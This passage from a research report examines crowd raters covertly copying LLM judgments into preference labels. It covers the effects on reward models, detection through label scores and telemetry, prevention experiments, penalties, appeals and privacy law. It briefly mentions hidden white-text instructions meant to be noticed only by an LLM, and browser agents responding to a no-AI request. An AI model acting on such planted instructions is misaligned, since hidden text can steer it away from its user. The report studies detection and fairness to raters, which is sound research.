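The mechanism's main guarantee covers what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies, in which a rater answers some items honestly and copies or guesses on the rest. It doesn't cover raters who form their own view of an item and then combine it with the LLM's. A rater can easily do this by reading both responses, asking a chatbot and letting its answer settle the doubtful cases, although Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies complex, impractical and more like malice than laziness.

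People are easily swayed by labels that an LLM suggests. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, annotators labelled themes in 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Some worked unaided, while others saw an LLM's suggestions. The majority of five annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested when they worked unaided, and between 81% and 87% when they saw the suggestions.

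The annotators didn't ask for the suggestions or hide anything. A rater who seeks out a chatbot's opinion might trust it more, or might ask only when in doubt. Annotators who saw GPT-4's labels also took longer, spending 66 to 79 seconds on each quote compared with 54 seconds for those working alone, though an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the difference. A developer looking for suspiciously fast work would not have noticed these annotators.

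A label score might not detect them either. The honest rater in the earlier example says B on 30% of the items where the LLM prefers A. If using the LLM leads this rater to change half of those answers to A, and the peer shares all the B answers that remain, the score becomes 0.85 − 0.64 = 0.21. That is almost the same as before, although the data has lost half of the rater's disagreement with the LLM.

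### What contaminated labels do to a reward model

The value of detecting copied labels depends on how much damage they do. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons after corrupting between 0% and 50% of the labels. Wu then measured the margin, which is how much higher, on average, the model scored the response people had preferred. The margin fell by half when about 16% of the labels were corrupted for a small model and about 33% for a larger one.

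The usual measure of a reward model is how often it ranks the preferred response higher. This rate fell by less than one percentage point when 10% of labels were corrupted, and in the small model it was still above 61% when 30% were corrupted. A developer who tracked only this measure could miss substantial label corruption.

Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 candidate answers to a prompt, and judged the choices with a model trained on clean labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as corruption increased. At 50% corruption, the benefit was gone, but the corrupted model's own scores for its choices kept rising with the number of candidates.

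In this experiment, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in randomly chosen pairs. An LLM agrees with people much of the time, so a rater who copies one leaves many labels unchanged. If the LLM and the rater would agree on 70% of items, as in the worked example, then 20% of raters copying it would change only 6% of labels. More than half of the raters would have to copy before 16% of labels changed.

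Random swaps may be a poor guide to covert LLM use, even though that result makes it look fairly harmless. They are as likely to favour one kind of answer as another, so they mostly make the reward model less confident. An LLM's departures from human judgment follow a pattern that a reward model can learn. They probably also fall mainly on close calls. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal nearly vanished, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Nobody seems to have run the relevant test, which would repeat the experiment with labels that raters copied from an LLM.

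Schroeder and colleagues used F1 to score GPT-4's theme labels against the human majority. The same labels scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. A developer whose graders secretly consult the system they are grading could see a similar increase and mistake it for progress.

### Removing raters changes the answer

A developer who deletes the raters with the worst label scores can change what the remaining data appear to show. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how consistently people rated similar prompts. In one dataset, the typical annotator gave clearly conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

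In a second dataset, less consistent annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtered labels would train a better reward model.

They measured inconsistency, not LLM use, and a filter for inconsistency could remove honest raters and keep those who copy from an LLM. A peer prediction score should be better at detecting copying, but it would still give low scores to honest raters whose answers are inconsistent. The developer could at least compute its results with and without the low scorers, and look closely at any conclusion that changes.

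Asking suspected raters to defend their labels may not help much. Wu also had 50 people on Prolific choose between AI responses and explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and many justified the choice. If people can sincerely defend a choice they never made, a good explanation is weak evidence that the choice was theirs.

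### Combining label scores with telemetry

Label scores and browser telemetry fail in different cases. A rater who uses an LLM on a phone can avoid telemetry but not a label score. A label score may wrongly flag an honest rater whose taste matches the LLM's, but telemetry is less likely to, because that rater has no particular reason to copy the whole item and leave the page. A developer could therefore combine the two by multiplying their likelihood ratios.

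Suppose that 60% of copiers and 12% of honest raters have a low label score, a likelihood ratio of 5. Suppose also that 50% of copiers and 5% of honest raters trigger a telemetry flag for repeatedly copying most of an item and leaving the page, a ratio of 10. These figures are invented, and the table uses a base rate of 8%.

| Evidence about a rater | Likelihood ratio | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|
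| None | 1 | 8% |
| Low label score, no telemetry collected | 5 | 30% |
| Telemetry flag, no label score computed | 10 | 47% |
| Low label score, telemetry collected but no flag | 2.6 | 19% |
| Both flags, if independent | 50 | 81% |

Neither flag alone makes copying more likely than not, but together they are fairly strong evidence of it. The multiplication is valid only if the flags are independent among copiers and also among honest raters, meaning that within each group, raters with one flag are no more or less likely to have the other.

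Honest raters could easily break this condition. Someone working in a second language might trigger the telemetry flag by copying each item into a translator, and also lower their label score by missing nuances that other raters notice. Suppose 40% of the honest raters whom telemetry flags also have low label scores, instead of 12%. The share of honest raters with both flags then rises from 0.6% to 2%, the combined ratio falls from 50 to 15, and the probability of copying drops from 81% to 57%.

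Dependence among copiers can have the opposite effect. People who copy every item are more likely to trigger both flags than people who copy a few, so multiplying the ratios could understate the evidence against heavy copiers. The developer needs to know how often the two flags occur together in each group, but can't get that from existing data. Zhang and colleagues' simulated cheaters had no browsers, and the telemetry studies did not compute label scores of this kind. The randomised experiment proposed earlier for clicked ratings could measure both flags if each person labelled enough items that others had also labelled.

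A developer could also score each rater separately on the items where they left the page and the items where they stayed. Someone who leaves to ask an LLM should score near zero on the first set and normally on the second. Someone who leaves to check facts should do about as well on both, or better on the items they checked. Comparing the two scores would be fairer to an honest rater who shares the LLM's taste, because that rater would score low on both. People may leave more often on difficult items, so the developer would have to check how other raters scored on the same ones. For a rater who left on 60 of 180 items, the difference between the two scores in the worked example would be only about two standard errors.

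## The case for prevention and for limits on monitoring raters

Developers can use telemetry and label scores to find raters who have already used an LLM, but both methods put some honest raters under suspicion. A developer could instead try to make covert use less common. If that works, the labels improve without anyone being accused. Monitoring also records the behaviour of every rater, including those who never break a rule, and detection rates don't measure this drawback.

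### Asking workers not to, and making it harder

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* describes the main experiment on prevention. In July 2023, the researchers gave 720 Prolific workers the abstract-summarising task from their earlier study. They randomly split the workers into nine groups, one for each combination of three sets of instructions and three versions of the page.

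Some workers got only the ordinary instructions. Others got an indirect request, which asked for the best human-generated responses and for summaries in the worker's own words. Others got a direct request, which told them not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and that the researchers would be monitoring for it. The page showed the abstract as ordinary text, showed it as an image, or blocked copying and pasting. The table gives the share of LLM use in each group, as estimated by a text classifier.

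| Instructions | Ordinary page | Abstract as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle reduced estimated use by a little over 40%. On average across the table, each obstacle lowered use by about seven percentage points and the direct request by about six. The indirect request lowered it by only two points, which was not statistically significant. Each group had about 80 people, so the individual figures are imprecise. The 27.6% could be anywhere from 21% to 35%, and the 15.9% from 12% to 20%.

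The obstacles may have worked by removing the reward for using an LLM. When the page had an obstacle, suspected LLM users no longer finished significantly faster than everyone else.

The direct request included a threat of monitoring, so the experiment can't show whether the request or the threat changed people's behaviour. This weakens it as evidence for prevention without surveillance. Prolific cites the experiment as evidence that "explicit, reasoned instructions" cut AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%, but the request gave workers no real reason. Those percentages also come from the study's narrowest measure, which counted only people who finished implausibly fast or pasted ChatGPT's trailing blank lines. By the classifier's estimate, the direct request alone reduced use from 27.6% to 24.0%.

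The direct request also had a drawback, as workers who got it kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. The researchers suspect it made them reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract, even though the task allowed this. A rater who reads a stern warning about AI might similarly stop using a search engine or a spellchecker.

Raters can now get around the image obstacle by giving ChatGPT a screenshot, because the model gained the ability to read images while the researchers were writing their article.

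### The same measures in a survey

In their survey about drones, Xu and Malkin tested an obstacle and a request separately. They blocked copying and pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk and estimate that at least 27.5% used an LLM anyway, compared with 83.7% in the ordinary version of the survey. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the usual rules for detecting LLM use depend on paste events, so they had to judge the blocked group by reading each response and its log.

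Some participants seem to have got around the block on pasting. Keystroke data was missing for 13.7% of participants, possibly because they had disabled the survey's script and could then paste freely. One gave a 72-word answer to the question about a dinner guest, choosing Ada Lovelace for "a mix of brilliant insights and poetic curiosity".

Others apparently stopped using an LLM but still didn't do the work. In this group, 29.4% of responses were low quality, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies. Xu and Malkin consider this worse than in the ordinary version, but they don't give a comparable percentage for that version. They recommend leaving copying and pasting enabled, though they suspect that blocking them would work better on other platforms.

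This failure would be harder to notice in a preference-labelling task. A worker who gives up on a written question leaves a visibly bad answer, but a rater who gives up on a comparison can click A or B at random, and the label looks like any other. A developer who blocked copying might therefore end up with random labels instead of LLM-generated ones and think the problem was solved.

On a page at the start of a Prolific survey, Xu and Malkin told 50 people that the study needed the "real opinions of real people" and asked them to agree not to use AI. None of the 50 triggered a flag, compared with four of the 50 people (8%) who got the ordinary survey.

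This result is encouraging but statistically weak. The reported p-value of .970 includes a correction for the many comparisons in the study. Tested alone, a difference of four against zero would have a p-value of about .12, which is still not significant. Reliably detecting a drop from 8% to 4% would take roughly 550 people in each group. Even so, a request is easy to add and lets honest people know what is allowed. It also deterred the browser agents in most runs, and whenever Perplexity did proceed, it chose the option stating that it could not guarantee to avoid AI.

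No one appears to have tested either measure on preference labels. Blocking copying might matter more there than in a survey, because a rater who answers by clicking only needs to copy the item into an LLM, not paste text back. But it would also stop raters from copying a name into a search engine or copying a response's code to run it, and it wouldn't stop them from using phones or screenshots.

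### What requesters do now

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers who hire crowdworkers about how they have responded to LLM use. Of the 44 who had noticed LLM-written answers, 41 had expected them, and 31 of those 41 had taken precautions. Twenty-one had warned workers about LLM use, 19 had used attention checks, ten had disabled copying and pasting, and six had added CAPTCHAs. Five of the other ten didn't know what to do. We can't tell from these numbers which precautions work, because everyone in this group had found LLM use.

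When they found suspicious answers, 25 of the 44 excluded them from the data. Seventeen rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment, while 13 took no action against anyone. The most common signs were writing style and speed, so some workers probably lost pay on very weak evidence. Velutharambath and colleagues raise the same concern about penalties based on unreliable signals.

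Many respondents preferred to change the task by making it shorter, more meaningful and more engaging. Developers can do this only to a limited extent when raters must repeatedly compare long AI responses. Prolific's main suggestion, to ask about personal experiences that an LLM cannot know, is also hard to apply to rating. A developer could ask raters how a response struck them personally, but not when their job is to apply the developer's own criteria.

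Developers can also reduce covert LLM use by permitting some uses. About half of the 120 researchers who answered a question on acceptable use could accept LLMs for certain purposes, most often for polishing grammar. Fourteen considered them never acceptable. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest giving workers examples of permitted and forbidden uses and asking them to disclose what they did. A developer could let raters use an LLM to translate a prompt or correct a rationale, but forbid them to ask it which response is better. Raters who used LLMs only in permitted ways would then have no reason to hide it, and the developer could compare labels made with and without LLM help.

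### Locked-down browsers and screen recording

Some exams run in a locked-down browser that prevents students from opening other programs or unrelated websites. Xu and Malkin suggest that crowdsourcing platforms offer something similar. This would block chatbots in other tabs without requiring anyone to interpret a log, though raters could still use a chatbot on their phones. It would also block encyclopedias, code editors and the raters' own notes, so for tasks that depend on checking facts, the developer would have to supply approved tools inside the locked browser.

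They describe screen recording as a last resort, since it invades privacy and people can still evade it. Unlike focus loss, a recording would show where the rater went, but it would also show the developer everything else on the screen, and somebody would have to watch it.

For raters working at home on their own computers, a locked browser that restricts what they can do may be less intrusive than software that records what they did. This assumes that the locked browser doesn't also collect data and that raters can close it between tasks.

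### What a flag can justify

Prevention will not stop everyone, so a developer that keeps logs still has to decide what to do with flagged raters. The possible responses differ greatly in how much they would harm a rater who did nothing wrong.

| Response | Harm to an honest rater | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a person | A delay, and a stranger may read what they typed or pasted | Mostly |
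| Warning | Worry, and a reason to stop looking things up | Yes, by withdrawing it |
| Excluding the labels but paying | No lost income, but their judgments no longer count | Yes, if the developer kept the labels |
| Withholding pay | Lost wages, and often a mark on their record | Yes, if they appeal and win |
| Suspension | Loss of future work, possibly their main income | Only partly, since the missed tasks are gone |

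A simple rule shows how much evidence each response needs. Let p be the probability that a flagged rater used AI, B the benefit of responding this way to someone who did, and H the harm of doing so to someone who did not. The response does more good than harm only if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (H + B).

Suppose a developer thinks that withholding an honest rater's pay is nine times as bad as withholding a cheater's is good. It should then withhold pay only if p, the probability that the rater cheated, is above 90%. If rechecking an honest rater's labels does a tenth as much harm as rechecking a cheater's does good, p need only exceed about 9% to justify a recheck. At a base rate of 8%, tab switching alone has a precision of 28%, which would justify a recheck but is far too low to justify withholding pay.

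Successful prevention makes punishment harder to justify, because flags become less reliable as fewer people use AI. If a developer reduced covert use from 27.6% to 15.9%, as in the 2023 experiment, the precision of the tab-switching flag would fall from about 63% to about 45%.

Excluding suspect labels while still paying for them is often the best compromise. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, whether or not they suspected LLM use. If 8% of raters use LLMs, a developer using the better flag considered earlier would exclude the work of just under 8% of raters. Refusing to pay them would save at most that share of rater pay, and about one in 14 of the people refused would be honest. The weakness of paying everyone is that raters may learn they can cheat and still be paid.

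A developer who intends to withhold pay should at least say so beforehand. Northeastern University's *Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) advises researchers to define fraudulent responses in advance and to state in the consent form when they may withhold pay.

### Flags and appeals on Prolific

Prolific has the most detailed public rules on handling flagged responses. Its *What to do with flagged responses?* separates rejecting a submission, which denies payment and counts against the participant, from excluding it from the analysis, which does neither. Suspicion alone is not grounds for rejection. Researchers should write down their exclusion rules before collecting data, then report whether their conclusions change when they put the excluded responses back.

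The rules are less cautious when Prolific's own check is involved. It rates each submission High, Mixed or Low. For a Mixed rating, researchers should look at the case and consider any explanation from the participant. For a Low rating, they should confirm it with a "brief manual review" and reject the submission. It is unclear what this review could confirm, because the check analyses behaviour and the researcher mainly has the written answer. An honest answer drafted in a word processor may look ordinary.

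A flag on Prolific affects the participant before any researcher makes a decision, although Prolific tells participants that a flag is "a signal for the researcher to review, not a decision". The participant gets a warning, and repeated flags can lead to a temporary restriction from all studies, which the support team cannot lift or shorten. Prolific promises a thorough review by a person before it puts an account on hold because of flags, but makes no such promise for temporary restrictions. These restrictions would do the most harm to honest people whose working habits keep triggering the check.

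If a researcher on Prolific rejects a submission, the participant can ask the researcher to reconsider and then open a dispute. If the dispute succeeds, Prolific pays the reward and marks the submission as "returned", which doesn't harm the participant's account. If it fails, the decision is final unless the participant has new evidence, and Prolific might not notify them separately. Researchers face some risk too, because Prolific's *Why is my researcher account on hold* lists invalid rejections as a possible reason for a hold.

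Participants can't easily produce new evidence if they don't know what the original evidence was. Banks (2025), in *Balancing transparency and security in authenticity detection*, explains that Prolific withholds some details of its signals to keep the system secure. The secrecy has a good reason, because people who know the rules can evade them, but it leaves honest participants having to prove that they didn't use an LLM. Banks also notes that a single rejection after an authenticity check does not put an account on hold unless the participant's overall rejection rate is already too high.

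### Private text and assistive technology

A log of pasted text records whatever the rater pastes from the clipboard. A rater who means to paste a quotation may instead paste a password or a message from a doctor. Crowd_Frame would keep that text even if the rater deleted it at once. Its keystroke records could also preserve a sentence that the rater typed and then deleted.

Much of this collection is unnecessary. Xu and Malkin's copy-and-paste rule depends only on whether a paste is at least ten words long and comes from outside the task. A script in the rater's browser could check both, search the paste for stray text such as "Ask ChatGPT", and send the developer only the results. The developer could not then examine the paste later, which would matter in a dispute, but it could ask the rater for permission to keep the text in those cases.

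People with disabilities risk being wrongly flagged, because dictation, voice control and similar tools can produce the same records as an LLM or a bot. Prolific tells researchers not to run its bot check on studies that require accessibility tools. This doesn't protect participants who use such tools in other studies, although Prolific's advice on flagged responses mentions accessibility tools as an innocent explanation for a "Mixed" bot result.

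Prevention can exclude the same people. A screen reader cannot read text in an image unless the page also supplies the words, which would defeat the purpose of the image. Hidden instructions that only an LLM should notice cause similar problems. Xu and Malkin think white text on a white background is worth trying, but Prolific warns that it can produce false positives among people who use assistive technology or a dark display mode.

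### What the law requires

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has guidance on monitoring anyone who does work for an organisation, including gig workers. Under *Data protection and monitoring workers*, an employer must have a clear purpose for monitoring and choose the least intrusive means of achieving it. The employer must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before any high-risk processing, such as keystroke monitoring. Secret monitoring is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances, and workers should be able to see and challenge the results.

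One of the ICO's examples closely resembles monitoring for focus loss. An employer measures how long people spend in a case-management program and uses the reports to judge their performance. Some workers must do certain tasks outside the program because of adjustments for a disability. The monitoring is unfair unless the employer takes that outside work into account.

Employers often rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis, which requires them to show that the monitoring is necessary and that workers' rights do not override it. A developer clearly has an interest in genuine labels. It is harder to show that monitoring is necessary when the signal has never been tested on preference labelling, especially if the developer could get similar information by analysing labels it already holds. Employers can rarely rely on consent instead, because the ICO, the UK regulator, considers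 that workers seldom have a free choice. The ICO would therefore give little weight to Scale AI's reply to the complaints about Outlier, that its workers agree to its practices.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to rater telemetry. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, adds rules for companies that organise paid work through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Its monitoring rules cover online work and self-employed people. A vendor that supplies raters to AI developers would probably fall under the directive, but a developer that hires raters directly for its own models might not, because the directive covers only companies that provide a service at a customer's request.

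Several of the directive's rules bear directly on telemetry:

- Platforms may not process data about private conversations, or collect data while a person is neither working nor offering to work.
- They must tell workers which kinds of data and actions they monitor and why, and on what grounds they suspend accounts or refuse payment.
- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.
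- A worker who loses pay or access because of an automated system must get written reasons, and can request a review that the platform has to answer within two weeks.

The duty to explain conflicts with the secrecy that detection seems to need. A platform would have to disclose the main parameters of an automated decision and their relative importance, so it could hardly keep its signals as secret as Prolific does or as the reviewers in Cox's article had to. A timed restriction imposed by software would be hard to reconcile with the rule about human decisions.

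The directive also forbids platforms from inferring a worker's disability from monitoring data. This may complicate automatic detection of screen-reader users, even when the aim is to exempt them from flags. Letting raters declare that they use assistive technology, without asking why, seems safer.

Only four EU member states wrote these protections into national law by the directive's deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the countries that had adopted the necessary laws. The directive covers only work done inside the EU, so it does not protect a rater in Nairobi or Manila.

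Raters have said little on record about being monitored, apart from individual accounts like the one by Salomons, and there appears to be no survey of their views. The nearest figure is for the general public in the UK, where 70% told the ICO (2023) that they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive.

### What honest raters lose when nobody checks

Limiting monitoring also does harm, some of it to honest raters. When pay depends on the number of tasks completed, raters who copy a chatbot's judgments can finish more tasks and leave fewer for others. Their copying also lowers honest raters' label scores.

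Raters could also lose work. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers who depend on genuine human answers to consider laboratory or supervised studies, and one of their respondents already prefers a small in-house group. Each project that makes this switch takes paid work from people who were doing it properly. Xu and Malkin would like platforms to protect participants from false reports, but they also think Prolific's complex rejection rules probably lead researchers to report too little.

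A developer who asks raters not to use AI but collects no evidence can't tell whether the request worked, which is a serious objection to not checking at all. In the 2023 experiment, participants still used LLMs for an estimated 16% of summaries under the best combination of preventive measures, and the researchers knew this only because they measured it.

The objection is weaker against limits on what happens to individual raters. A developer could randomly show the request to half of its raters, log a sample of sessions in both halves, and remove the identities before anyone analyses the logs. It would learn whether the request reduces copying of whole items, and roughly how its pool compares with another vendor's, without being able to dock anyone's pay. Raters would still have to accept some logging, and the developer would have to tell them about it. The worst cheaters would keep their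 jobs until someone found other evidence against them.
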